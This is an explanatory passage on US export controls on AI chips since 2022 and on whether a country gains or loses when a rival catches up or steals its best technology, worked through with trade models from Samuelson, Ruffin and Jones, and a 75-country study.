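# Welfare effects of AI chip export controls and theft of frontier model weights

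## What are AI chips, model weights and export controls, and how is a country's welfare measured?

AI chips are the specialised processors that data centres use to train and run artificial intelligence models. An export control is a legal ban, or a licence requirement, on sending goods or technology abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to limit the AI chips that China can buy. Governments defend such controls mainly on national security grounds, but the controls also change what people earn and pay in the country that imposes them, the country they target and others that trade with both. A rival that cannot buy enough chips to train a leading model might instead steal a finished one. The owner's loss is then harder to work out than the loss of a stolen machine, because the owner still has the model.

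### From chip to model to service

An AI model is essentially a very long calculation. The computer converts text or images into numbers, multiplies them by other numbers stored in the model, adds up the results, and repeats this through many layers until it produces an answer. The stored numbers are the model weights, which developers set through training. The weights start out random. The model predicts, for example, the next word of a passage, and a program measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Developers repeat this over trillions of words. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). It is close to being a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at a given date.

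Nearly all of this work consists of multiplying grids of numbers, which is why AI uses graphics processing units, or GPUs. They were first built for games, which require many small calculations at the same time. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) explain that the same design suits AI better than the general-purpose processor of an ordinary computer. In 2017 Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, added circuits that multiply two four-by-four grids and add a third in one tick of the chip's clock, a total of 64 multiply-and-add steps. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI has doubled about every 1.43 years. At that pace, a buyer legally limited to a fixed level of performance falls behind by a factor of about four in three years.

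Once a developer has trained a model, it can sell access to it. The developer loads the weights onto chips in a data centre, and customers send in questions over the internet. They receive answers but never the weights. Every answer takes some chip time, so the developer still needs compute (the computing power available to train or run models) after training, for as long as it has users.

Economists call a chip a rival good because only one party can use it at a time. Its owner can rent it by the hour to someone on another continent, but no one else can use it during that hour, and theft deprives the owner of it. Model weights are a non-rival good because they are stored as a file, and copying the file leaves the original in place. At two bytes per number, Kimi K3's weights would take up 5.6 terabytes, which fits on a single data-centre disk. Some developers, including Moonshot, publish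 their weights so that anyone can download and run them. Others guard theirs closely because anyone who has the weights can run a copy without having paid for the training, though they still need chips to run it on.

Stealing a model's weights is, like gifts and copying, a form of uncompensated technology transfer, in which a rival acquires a production method without paying for it. A rival can also reproduce some of a model's capabilities by distillation, which means training its own model on that model's outputs.

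### Real income, welfare and the gains from trade

A country's real income is what its earnings can buy at the prices it faces. It rises when people earn more or when the things they buy get cheaper. One exporter's lost sales are therefore only part of the calculation, and are sometimes misleading, because the workers and factories behind those sales may supply other customers instead.

Trade economists usually reason from simple made-up examples. Suppose two countries, Home and Foreign, make only chips and cloth, and people in both spend half their income on each good. Home has 12 hours of labour and Foreign has 36.

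| | Home | Foreign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hours to make one chip | 1 | 6 |
| Hours to make one roll of cloth | 2 | 3 |
| Consumption without trade | 6 chips, 3 rolls | 3 chips, 6 rolls |
| Consumption with trade, one chip for one roll | 6 chips, 6 rolls | 6 chips, 6 rolls |

Home has an absolute advantage in both goods because it needs less labour than Foreign to make either, but it still gains by buying cloth from Foreign. Home could make two chips in the two hours it needs for a roll of cloth, while Foreign could make only half a chip in the three hours it needs. Foreign has a comparative advantage in cloth because it gives up fewer chips to make each roll, and Home has one in chips because it gives up less cloth to make each chip. If each country makes only the good in which it has the comparative advantage, Home makes 12 chips and Foreign makes 12 rolls. They then swap six chips for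 six rolls, which leaves Home with three more rolls than before and Foreign with three more chips, for the same hours of work.

The split of that gain depends on the terms of trade, the price of a country's exports divided by the price of its imports. Here one chip trades for one roll, so Home's terms of trade are 1. If Home's six exported chips fetched nine rolls, Home would be richer and Foreign poorer. If they fetched only three, Home would be no better off than without trade. A rival's progress or an export ban can change the terms of trade, and therefore a country's real income, even when its own workers' productivity stays the same.

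The invented case leaves out rent, which matters a good deal for AI chips. Rent is income above what was needed to make the supplier produce the good. Suppose a company would make a chip for $10,000, including a normal return to its investors, and sells it for $30,000. The other $20,000 is rent. A foreign sale at $10,000 would add little to the exporting country's income, because the same labour and capital could have earned about as much elsewhere. A sale at $30,000 adds about $20,000, which the country gives up if its government blocks the sale, unless another buyer takes the chip at the same price.

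A country's welfare is its real income plus whatever else a study counts as valuable, such as security. Two economists can agree on how many dollars an export control cost and still disagree about whether it raised welfare, because they put different values on weakening a rival's army or slowing its AI research.

The welfare effects differ from country to country, whichever measure is used. The exporter loses rent on the sales it blocks, but may gain from higher prices or a weaker competitor. The country refused chips pays more for compute or uses slower hardware, although its own chipmakers gain customers. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* that China's government also shielded Huawei, the country's leading maker of AI chips, from competition by telling Chinese companies to stop buying the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia was then allowed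 to sell them.

Third countries can gain or lose from export controls. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk that, partly through smuggling, Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips while China was shut out. These countries now need American permission to import the chips.

### US controls since 2022

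The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces most American export rules. It sets a review policy for each kind of item and destination. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse a licence unless there is a strong reason to grant it, and under "case-by-case" review they weigh each application on its merits. The rules also apply outside the United States. In June 2026 the German company Bosch agreed to pay a penalty of about $36 million for sending foreign-made sensors and automotive software to Huawei without a licence, according to the bureau's *News and Updates*. Controls on AI chips would do little if they didn't cover foreign-made goods, because factories outside the United States, mainly those of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, make the chips that Nvidia designs.

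The first broad controls date from 7 October 2022. According to a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, they covered advanced computing chips, transactions for supercomputers and certain semiconductor manufacturing equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the controls were meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make advanced chips "critical for military advantage".

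A year later, on 17 October 2023, the Bureau released tighter controls to close off ways around the first set. Most took effect on 17 November. Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Significant New Controls On Advanced Semiconductors* (2023) reports that the licence requirement for advanced chips now extended to 24 countries from which officials feared chips would be re-exported, and to 22 countries under a US arms embargo.

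The Biden administration went much further in its last days, in January 2025, with the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions, and for the first time controlled the weights of the most advanced models. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but they never had to, because that month the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime.

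The next large change loosened the controls. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved customers in China in exchange for a 25% surcharge, as Albergotti reported. The H200 was a generation behind Nvidia's best chip but far more powerful than the H20. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the change could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold.

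The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from 15 January, then set the licensing terms. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applications to ship the H200 and similar or weaker chips from the United States to China. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from American customers. Its total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what it has shipped for use in the United States, so an exporter that has shipped 400,000 chips for American use may ship at most 200,000 to China and Macau. An independent laboratory must also test the chips in the United States before export.

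The government collects its 25% through that last condition, although the licensing rule itself sets no such charge. The Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) is a presidential proclamation that puts a 25% duty on certain advanced chips imported from 15 January 2026 onward. It does not mention China. It exempts chips for American data centres, research, startups and most other domestic uses, and it allows no refund if the importer re-exports the chips. The law firm White & Case explains in *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* that H200s are made abroad and that those bound for China must enter the United States for testing, which makes them subject to the duty. On a chip with a customs value of $30,000, the US Treasury would collect $7,500. Whether that money comes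 out of Nvidia's rent or the Chinese buyer pays it depends on how far Nvidia can raise its price.

In June 2026 the government briefly applied the same legal tool to models. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred the American developer Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (Fortune, 2026). The order was legally a licence requirement, and it also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*), and access returned on 1 July.

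*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) calls this the first US export control on an AI model. It was the first that officials enforced, but the earlier Diffusion Rule had also covered model weights, though that control was not enforced. The episode illustrated, on a small scale, the risk third countries take by depending on US models. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy.

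The most recent rule, which the Bureau released on 16 November 2026 and put into force on the 19th, covers chips that Chinese companies use without importing them. Earlier controls restricted where chips could be shipped, so a company in China could not buy the best ones but could lawfully rent time on them in a data centre in Malaysia, for example, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre anywhere abroad that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another embargoed country. The unit combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. McGuire puts the limit at roughly 800 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 200 of its newer Blackwell chips, whereas training or running a frontier model takes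 at least thousands. The rule also applies to chips already installed, and a foreign data centre must get authorisation before it starts renting them out above the limit, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for certain companies with American ties. The United Arab Emirates' government and selected companies won licence-free access in July, but the rule limits that access to transactions among preapproved parties, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule also formally repeals the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. It is an interim rule, open for public comment until 19 January 2027. It does not cover data centres inside the United States, and McGuire expects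 Chinese companies to move their rented computing from Malaysia to Northern Virginia unless the Commerce Department closes that gap. If they move, American data centres will earn the rental income that Malaysian ones earn now, and the Chinese companies will keep their computing power.

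## Can a country become poorer when a rival catches up in its best industry?

In theory it can. A country's gains from trade depend on what its partner can make, so if the partner learns to make a product it used to buy, the country can lose some or all of those gains. Paul Samuelson showed this with a worked example in *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists Supporting Globalization* (2004). His example has only two countries, and the answer changes when there are more. A later study of 75 countries found that the United States would gain slightly if China's weakest industries caught up.

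### Samuelson's example

In Samuelson's example, the United States has 100 workers, China has 1,000, and both countries can make two goods. Samuelson only numbers the goods, but here good 1 is chips and good 2 is clothing. In a given period, an American worker can make 2 chips or half a unit of clothing, and a Chinese worker can make one-twentieth of a chip or one-fifth of a unit of clothing. Everyone spends half their income on each good, so Samuelson can measure a country's real income as the square root of the product of its chip consumption and its clothing consumption.

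Without trade, each country puts half its workers into each industry. The United States makes 100 chips and 25 units of clothing, so its real income is the square root of 100 × 25, which is 50, or 0.5 per head. China makes 25 chips and 100 units of clothing, so its real income is also 50, but only 0.05 per head.

The United States gives up four chips for every unit of clothing it makes, while China gives up a quarter of a chip. When trade opens, the United States therefore makes only chips (200) and China makes only clothing (200 units). They swap 100 chips for 100 units of clothing, so each country consumes 100 of each. Real income doubles in both countries, to 1.0 per head in the United States and 0.1 in China.

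Now suppose China gets four times better at making clothing, the good it already exports. It makes 800 units, and the price of clothing falls to a quarter of a chip. The Americans still sell 100 chips but receive 400 units of clothing for them, so their income rises to 2.0 per head although their own factories haven't improved. China's income doubles too, because having four times as much to sell outweighs the lower price. But China could lose if buyers were less willing to take the extra clothing. In an appendix, Samuelson keeps the same fourfold productivity gain but lets the price fall to a sixteenth of a chip, which leaves China with a fifth of world income instead of half. China's total real income then drops from 100 to 64.

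The case that made the paper famous starts from the original numbers, except that China improves at making chips, from 0.05 chips per worker to 0.8. A Chinese worker still makes fewer than half as many chips as an American. But China now gives up four chips for each unit of clothing, the same as the United States, so neither country gains from trade, and trade stops. The Americans go back to making 100 chips and 25 units of clothing, and their income falls to 0.5 per head.

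| | US real income per head | China's real income per head |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No trade | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Free trade | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Free trade after China improves at clothing | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| After China improves at chips instead | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The American loss comes from worse terms of trade. Everyone in the example has a job both before and after China catches up. An American worker still produces 2 chips, but those chips used to buy 2 units of clothing and now buy only half a unit. The world is richer, since China's total income rises by 100 and the American total falls by 50. China could compensate the United States and still gain, but market forces don't make it do so.

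Samuelson notes that this arithmetic is the same whether China improves through its own research or by imitation. In other cases, though, a country can gain from having its technology copied.

A rival's progress rarely ends trade altogether, so Samuelson added a milder case with a third good, say machinery. People now spend a third of their income on each good. At first, an American worker can make one machine and a Chinese worker a tenth of one, and each country makes its own machinery. Then China's productivity in machinery doubles, which is just enough to end American production. All 100 Americans now make chips, and the United States imports its machinery. It trades more, with chip exports rising from 67 to 133, but its real income falls by 20.63%. China has moved workers from clothing to machinery to supply both countries, so clothing is scarcer and a unit now costs two chips instead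 of one. Americans consume as many chips and machines as before but half as much clothing.

With three goods, the harm Samuelson described occurs while trade is growing. This addresses a common criticism that the harm comes from a collapse in trade, which hardly resembles the last few decades.

Samuelson thought history was full of such cases, such as when textile and shoe factories moved from New England to the American South. He also noted that the US share of world output had fallen from almost half in 1945 to perhaps a fifth or a quarter. This decline is weak evidence for his argument, because a country's share shrinks whenever others grow faster, even if their growth makes that country richer. Samuelson described the effect as a headwind that slowed American growth, and did not think Americans had become poorer in absolute terms.

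### Does the loss justify protection?

Samuelson wrote that his results did not show whether countries should protect their industries, and that a democracy that tried to defend itself by protecting them might end up "gratuitously shooting itself in the foot". Conversable Economist's *Evidence on the Samuelson Conjecture* (2014) recalls a run of articles claiming he had proven that trade was harming the US economy, a conclusion he had not drawn.

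Dixit and Grossman (2005) made the point more firmly in *The Limits of Free Trade*. Once China has become more productive, the United States is poorer, but closing its borders to trade would make it poorer still. In the three-good case, China's progress in machinery cuts total American income from 52.9 to 42.0. If the United States then stopped trading and made all three goods itself, its income would fall further, to 33.3.

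The comparison is between free trade and no trade, so it leaves open whether a large country could gain from a limited restriction that raised the price of its exports. It also covers only what to do after the rival has caught up. Under its own assumptions, Samuelson's example gives the United States a reason to want to prevent China from learning to make chips. The example is therefore more relevant to export controls on technology, and to theft, than to the tariffs people argued about in 2004.

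### Would the loss be real, and would it last?

Samuelson illustrated his argument with call-centre work that moved from South Dakota to Bombay. Bhagwati, Panagariya and Srinivasan (2004), in *The Muddles over Outsourcing*, replied that buying services from abroad by telephone or internet is a kind of trade and normally brings the usual gains. They also judged the number of American jobs involved to be minuscule. This seems right about call centres, where an American bank starts to import a service it used to buy at home. But it does not answer Samuelson's main example, in which a country loses exports because its customer learns to make the product, as happens to the United States when China learns to make its own chips.

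Panagariya discussed that second situation in *Defending the Case for Free Trade* (2005), his testimony to the US-China Commission, which advises Congress. He accepted that if China learned to build the aircraft it then imported, the price of American aircraft would fall and so would American incomes. Trade economists had known this, he said, since Harry Johnson's papers of the 1950s, when people worried about growth in Europe and Japan. But he doubted that the loss would be large. He expected China and India to buy more American exports as they grew richer. He also expected their trade with the United States to become more like its trade with Europe and Japan, in which rich countries sell each other different versions of similar products.

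The first reason is weaker than it seems. In the two-good example, Chinese consumers already become twice as rich and spend half of their new income on chips, but they buy chips made in China. Extra demand helps the United States only if American products remain different from Chinese ones, so Panagariya's case rests mostly on the second reason. How far it applies to AI depends on whether buyers treat a Chinese chip or model as a substitute for an American one or want both.

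Samuelson's mechanism requires the US terms of trade (the price of its exports relative to its imports) to get worse. Dixit and Grossman observed that they had, if anything, improved since 1990.

In *Can Productivity Progress in China Hurt the USA?*, Cheng and Zhang (2007) built their own three-good model and agreed with Samuelson that progress in one country can hurt another by changing which goods each exports. But they found that the loss is less permanent than his example suggests, because continued progress in the same country is likely to benefit everyone in the long run.

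Samuelson's own two-good numbers behave in the same way if China keeps improving at chips past the point where he stopped:

| Chips a Chinese worker can make | What the US exports | US real income per head |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | Chips | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | Chips | 1.0 |
| 0.4 | Chips | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | Nothing | 0.5 |
| 1.6 | Clothing | 0.71 |
| 3.2 | Clothing | 1.0 |

The first fourfold improvement in Chinese chipmaking does not reduce American income, because China still does at least as well by making clothing and buying its chips. After that, Chinese workers start to move from clothing to chips, and clothing becomes more expensive. American income is lowest when the two countries give up the same number of chips for each unit of clothing. If China keeps improving, those numbers differ again, and the United States gains from trade once more, now by exporting clothing.

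Samuelson would not have disputed this arithmetic. By "permanent" he meant for as long as the new technologies still apply. He allowed that a series of foreign inventions could keep reducing American gains, though he thought this unlikely. So the two papers differ mainly over what happens after the rival catches up. The loss lasts if the rival then stops improving, but may eventually be undone if it keeps improving. That could take a long time, and in the table the recovery requires the United States to switch from its best industry to its worst.

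### A test with 75 countries

*The Global Welfare Impact of China* (Di Giovanni, Levchenko and Zhang, 2014) tested Samuelson's conjecture in a general equilibrium model, in which prices, wages and output in all markets adjust together. The model covers 75 countries and 19 manufacturing sectors, plus one sector for everything countries do not trade. Producers use labour, capital and one another's products, and shipping goods abroad is costly. Welfare in the model means real income.

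The estimates of each country's productivity in each sector come mainly from trade data for 2000 to 2007. If a country buys more of its own machinery than its distance from other suppliers and its trade agreements would predict, it is probably either good at making machinery or has cheap labour and materials. The estimates therefore adjust for labour and material costs. On average, China was about 34% as productive as the world's leaders. It reached 45% to 50% in its best sectors, which included clothing, but only about 25% in its worst, which included computing machinery and precision instruments.

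They then compared two futures. In the balanced one, China becomes 14% more productive in every sector, about as much as over the previous decade. In the unbalanced one, its average productivity also rises by 14%, but its weak sectors catch up until China is equally far behind the leaders in every sector. If Samuelson's fear applied to the real world, rich countries should do worse in the second future.

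| Change in real income (%) | Balanced growth in China | Unbalanced growth in China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China | 11.43 | 10.57 |
| United States | 0.014 | 0.178 |
| Japan | 0.042 | 0.095 |
| South Korea | 0.054 | 0.586 |
| Taiwan | 0.088 | 0.547 |
| Malaysia | 0.086 | 1.698 |
| Switzerland | 0.024 | −0.070 |
| Average of the 74 other countries | 0.01 | 0.42 |

Most countries gain more from unbalanced growth than from balanced growth, and only Switzerland, Norway and Nigeria lose from unbalanced growth. The United States gains about 13 times as much from unbalanced growth, though both gains are tiny. The pattern held in versions of the analysis that allowed for trade deficits, added farming and mining, and changed several other assumptions.

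Samuelson's mechanism still operates in this model. Countries that become more similar to China in the unbalanced future tend to gain less from it. The economists also estimate what each country gains from trading with China at all, and find something like the loss Samuelson described. Nine of the 75 countries lose, with the largest losses in Honduras (0.27%) and El Salvador (0.21%). Most of them make textiles and clothing, as China does.

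In Samuelson's example, trade with China doubles American income, so America has a great deal to lose. But di Giovanni and colleagues estimate that this trade raises American income by only 0.11%.

### Why other countries change the answer

If the United States and China were the only two countries, the United States would be worst off when China's relative strengths matched its own. With more countries, American income depends on how China compares with all suppliers to the American market, including American ones.

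In a simple example, Americans gain even when China comes to match their strengths exactly. Suppose wages are equal everywhere and shipping is free, and give each country a technology score in each industry, with a higher score meaning lower costs. The United States scores 4 in chips and 1 in clothing, and the rest of the world outside China scores 1 and 4, so together they score 5 in each industry. China starts with 2 in each, so its relative strengths match its competitors' average. It then shifts to 4 in chips and 1 in clothing, the same scores as the United States. In the simplified model that di Giovanni and colleagues use to explain their result, prices are lower when the world total for chips multiplied by the world total for clothing is higher. That product rises from 7 × 7 = 49 to 9 × 6 = 54, so Americans can buy more.

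Something similar explains the results for the 75 countries. China's strong sectors, such as clothing, are ones in which many other countries are also productive, so one more good supplier adds little. Few countries are close to the leaders in computing machinery or precision instruments, so a new supplier there is worth more to buyers. Growth also raises China's wages and returns to capital, which almost exactly cancels the benefit that other countries get from its better technology when growth is balanced, but cancels less of it when growth is unbalanced.

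This may not carry over to AI chips. In the unbalanced future, China's average stays fixed because it gets worse at clothing and its other strong sectors, whereas most people who worry about China catching up expect it to keep its strengths. The sectors are also very broad, and computers are grouped with office machines and "other machinery". A country that is almost the only seller of a product has more export income to lose from a second supplier than a country with many competitors. Its own buyers would still gain from the lower price, so the net effect depends heavily on how much of the product it sells abroad.

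Both studies also hold American technology fixed, so they leave out any effect on the incentive to invent. They assume perfect competition too, so no company earns rent. When a Chinese rival forces Nvidia to cut its prices, the rent it loses on sales to American data centres stays in the country as savings for buyers, but the rent it loses on sales abroad does not. Samuelson deliberately set aside losses of this kind, including those from patents and eroding monopolies on knowledge, because he regarded them as temporary. In an industry where a chip may lead the market for only a year or two, these losses could easily exceed the lasting change in the terms of trade that he was trying to isolate.

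## Can a country gain when its best technology is stolen?

A country can gain when its best technology is stolen, under certain conditions. In Samuelson's example, China gets better at making chips but remains less than half as productive at it as the United States, and trade between them stops. Ruffin and Jones (2007), in *International Technology Transfer*, asked what happens if the rival instead gets the complete technology, as a gift or by theft. They found that the original owner can end up richer even though its best industry disappears, because its workers move to another industry and it buys its old product from the rival at a much lower price.

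### What the rival takes matters

The example has two countries and two goods, with chips again as good 1 and clothing as good 2. The home country has 100 workers, each of whom can make one chip or one unit of clothing per period. The foreign country has 480 workers and needs six of them to make a chip in that time, or four to make a unit of clothing. The home country is therefore more productive in both goods, but its lead is larger in chips.

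With free trade, the home country makes 100 chips and the foreign country makes 120 units of clothing. Everyone spends half their income on each good, so the countries swap 50 chips for 60 units of clothing. The home country's real income, measured as before by the square root of chips times clothing, is 54.8, compared with 50 without trade.

The table shows what happens if the foreign country becomes as good as the home country at making clothing, at both goods, or at chips alone. Ruffin and Jones work out the last row in full, and the rows above it follow from the same labour costs.

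| Technology taken | Home consumption | Home real income | Foreign real income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50 chips, 60 clothing | 54.8 | 54.8 |
| Clothing | 50 chips, 240 clothing | 109.5 | 109.5 |
| Chips and clothing | 50 chips, 50 clothing | 50.0 | 240.0 |
| Chips | 200 chips, 50 clothing | 100.0 | 120.0 |

The home country always gains if it loses only the technology for clothing, which it imports, because its supplier then makes four times as much clothing and the price falls. *Technology for Sale* (Beladi, Jones and Marjit, 1996) allows for bribes to persuade a country to adopt better technology. Such a bribe could make sense because the price can fall so far that the country with the new technology loses.

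The home country also gains if the rival improves at both goods in the same proportion. Suppose the foreign country needs one worker for a unit of clothing and 1.5 for a chip, a fourfold improvement in each. Home real income rises to 61.2. It can't rise further, because the foreign country would make all its own chips if they cost more than 1.5 units of clothing. Kemp and Shimomura (1988), in *The Impossibility of Global Absolute Advantage in the Heckscher-Ohlin Model of Trade*, concluded that if firms were rational and well informed, no country would remain better than all others at everything, because such a country would have an incentive to share its technology. That seems a poor description of real firms, because a company that gives its technology away loses sales itself, while the gain from cheaper imports is spread across the whole country.

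If the foreign country steals all of the home country's technology, the home country loses. Both countries then give up one chip for each unit of clothing, so they have no reason to trade, and home real income falls to 50. The foreign country gains far more than the home country loses. The foreign country could give the home country five units of each good, which would leave the home country slightly better off than before the theft, and still have 235 of each.

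Losing only the chip technology helps the home country, as losing only the clothing technology does, even though losing both hurts it. Losing only the chip technology reverses the difference between the two countries instead of removing it. The foreign country can now make chips as well as the home country, but it still needs four workers to make a unit of clothing, so it gives up four chips for each unit. The home country gives up only one. All 100 home workers therefore switch to clothing. They make 100 units, keep 50 and exchange the rest for 200 chips. Home consumers get slightly less clothing than before and four times as many chips.

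In this example, the owners of the chip companies lose their business, while people gain as consumers and as workers in the other industry. Ruffin and Jones compare this with televisions and cars, where the United States lost its lead and American workers now drive Subarus and watch Sony televisions. The comparison shows that a country can lose a leading industry and still live well, but not that Americans are richer than they would have been if they had kept the lead.

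A country could do better still by selling its technology. In *Why trade when you can transfer the technology*, Acharyya and Marjit (2023) show that transferring a technology for a fee can benefit both countries, sometimes more than trade would. So a country that gains from a theft may still have lost a fee the thief would have been willing to pay.

### The condition for a gain

There is a simple test for the case of stolen chip technology. Let a₁ and a₂ be the labour that the home country needs to make a chip and a unit of clothing, and let a₁∗ and a₂∗ be the labour that the foreign country needs before the theft. The home and foreign labour forces are L and L∗. Wages and prices are in units of clothing, and p is the price of a chip.

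A worker who earns w spends half on each good, which buys w/2 units of clothing and w/(2p) chips. The square root of their product is the worker's real income, w/(2√p). Before the theft, a home worker makes 1/a₁ chips and earns p/a₁. After it, a home worker makes 1/a₂ units of clothing and earns that amount, while the price of a chip changes to p′. So home real income per head is:

- before the theft: √p / (2a₁)
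- after the theft: 1 / (2a₂√p′)

Dividing the second by the first gives a₁ / (a₂√(pp′)).

The remaining step is to find the two prices. Before the theft, the home country makes L/a₁ chips and the foreign country makes L∗/a₂∗ units of clothing. People spend the same total amount on each good, so p × L/a₁ = L∗/a₂∗, which gives p = a₁L∗/(a₂∗L). After the theft, the foreign country makes both goods, so a chip must cost the amount of clothing that the foreign country gives up to make one. That is p′ = a₁/a₂∗. Putting both prices into the ratio gives:

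real income after ÷ real income before = (a₂∗/a₂) ÷ √(L∗/L)

The victim gains if this is more than 1, or in other words if **(a₂∗/a₂)² > L∗/L**.

The left side measures how much better the home country is at making the good it falls back on. The home country can gain only if it is better at this in absolute terms, not just relative to chips. The right side is the size of the foreign country. Before the theft, a larger foreign country makes more clothing and trades more of it for each chip, so the home country has more to lose. After the theft, the foreign country's costs set the price, so extra foreign workers don't affect it.

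In Ruffin and Jones's example, a₂∗/a₂ is 4 and L∗/L is 4.8. The home country gains because 4² = 16 is more than 4.8. The formula also gives the right amount, since 4/√4.8 and 100/54.8 are both about 1.83.

The answer is the opposite with Samuelson's numbers. In his example, American workers are 2.5 times as productive as Chinese workers at making clothing, and China has ten times as many workers. Since 2.5 squared, or 6.25, is less than 10, the United States loses if China steals its chip technology, and US income per head falls from 1.0 to 0.79.

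The formula assumes that each country makes only one good before the theft and that the foreign country makes both afterwards. That holds when L∗/L is between a₂∗/a₂ and a₁∗/a₁. If L∗/L is below that range but the foreign country still has more workers than the home country, the home country always gains from the theft, because it gained nothing from trade before. If L∗/L is above that range, the foreign country already made some of its own chips, and extra workers did not raise the price it paid for the rest. The test then becomes (a₂∗/a₂)² > a₁∗/a₁. The next table shows home real income after the theft as a multiple of its earlier level, first with Ruffin and Jones's labour costs and then with Samuelson's.

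| Foreign workers per home worker | Foreign country needs 6 times the labour for chips, 4 times for clothing | Foreign country needs 40 times the labour for chips, 2.5 times for clothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2.5 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.25 |
| 6.25 | 1.63 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.63 | 0.79 |
| 40 or more | 1.63 | 0.40 |

The home country never loses under the first set of costs, however large its rival, but under the second it loses once the rival has more than 6.25 times as many workers.

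China has roughly four times as many people as the United States. At that ratio, the United States would gain in this model if its workers were more than twice as productive as China's in the industry they moved to. Di Giovanni and colleagues estimated that China was at most about half as productive as the leaders even in its best sectors. By those estimates, the United States would be near the break-even point if its workers moved to one of those sectors, and comfortably above it if they moved to any other. But the estimates are old, and they measure the productivity of all inputs together rather than of labor alone, so they can't establish whether the United States would gain today.

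### Partial catch-up can be worse than theft

In Samuelson's model, the United States loses from a complete theft, but it loses more if China acquires only part of the technology. American income per head is 0.79 when China has the full American technology and a Chinese worker can make 2 chips, but 0.5 when a Chinese worker can make 0.8 chips, the point at which trade stops.

With the complete technology, China gives up ten chips for each unit of clothing while the United States still gives up four, so China buys clothing from the United States. The 100 Americans make 50 units of clothing, keep 25 and sell the other 25 for 250 chips. They used to consume 100 units of each good, and the extra chips don't fully make up for the lost clothing, but they are still much better off than with no trade. For their income to return to 1.0, China would have to make 3.2 chips per worker, 60% more than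 the Americans can. Theft alone can't get China there, because the Americans don't have technology that good to steal.

The same dip appears in Ruffin and Jones's example, where complete theft benefits the victim. If the foreign country cuts the labour it needs to make a chip from 6 workers to 4.8, nothing changes, because it still does at least as well by buying chips. At 4 workers, trade stops and home income falls to 50. As the requirement falls further, home income recovers, passing its original level below about 3.3 workers and reaching 100 at one worker.

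In both examples, the country is worst off when its rival becomes good enough to stop buying from it but not good enough to sell cheaply. A government that cares only about income therefore should not assume that giving a rival an inferior version of a technology is safer than giving it the original.

### More than two goods

Taylor's 2017 talk, *Comments on "The Main Contribution of the Ricardian Trade Theory"*, describes two-good models as good for teaching but poor for working out the effects of a change. A small change may do almost nothing, or it may switch a whole country from one industry to another. And when one country makes both goods, the other gets all the gains from trade. Both happen in Ruffin and Jones's result. The home country abandons chips completely, and the foreign country, which makes both goods after the theft, consumes exactly what it would with the stolen technology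 and no trade. The home country's income doubles partly because it gets all the gains from trade.

Jones and Ruffin (2008), in *The technology transfer paradox*, extended the analysis to any finite number of goods. They again assume two countries, one of which has better technology for every good. The other country takes the technology for the good in which the first has its greatest comparative advantage. If people everywhere spend an equal share of their income on each good, there are always some relative country sizes at which the victim gains. The result does not show that a gain is likely, or that any two actual countries have the relative sizes required.

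An example with three goods shows how the victim can gain without having to switch to a much less valuable product. Suppose that the home country has 300 workers and needs one worker to make a chip, a machine or a unit of clothing. The foreign country has 2,400 workers and needs eight for a chip, four for a machine and two for a unit of clothing. People in both countries spend a third of their income on each good. At first, the home country makes 300 chips, and its people consume 100 chips, 100 machines and 200 units of clothing. Then the foreign country steals the chip technology, so it also needs only one worker per chip. Home workers all switch to making machines, and their wages stay at four times foreign wages. Home consumption of machines and clothing doesn't change, but chips fall to a quarter of their old price, and home consumption of them rises from 100 to 400. Home real income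 rises by 59%.

With different country sizes, the home country loses. If the foreign country had 9,600 workers and originally needed 64 of them to make a chip, it would pay far more for imported chips before the theft. Home consumption would then be 100 chips, 400 machines and 800 units of clothing. After the theft it would be 400 chips, 100 machines and 200 units of clothing, as in the first case, but here real income would fall by 37%. A country should expect to lose if it is almost the only one able to make something that a very large customer wants.

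### How the assumptions affect the answer

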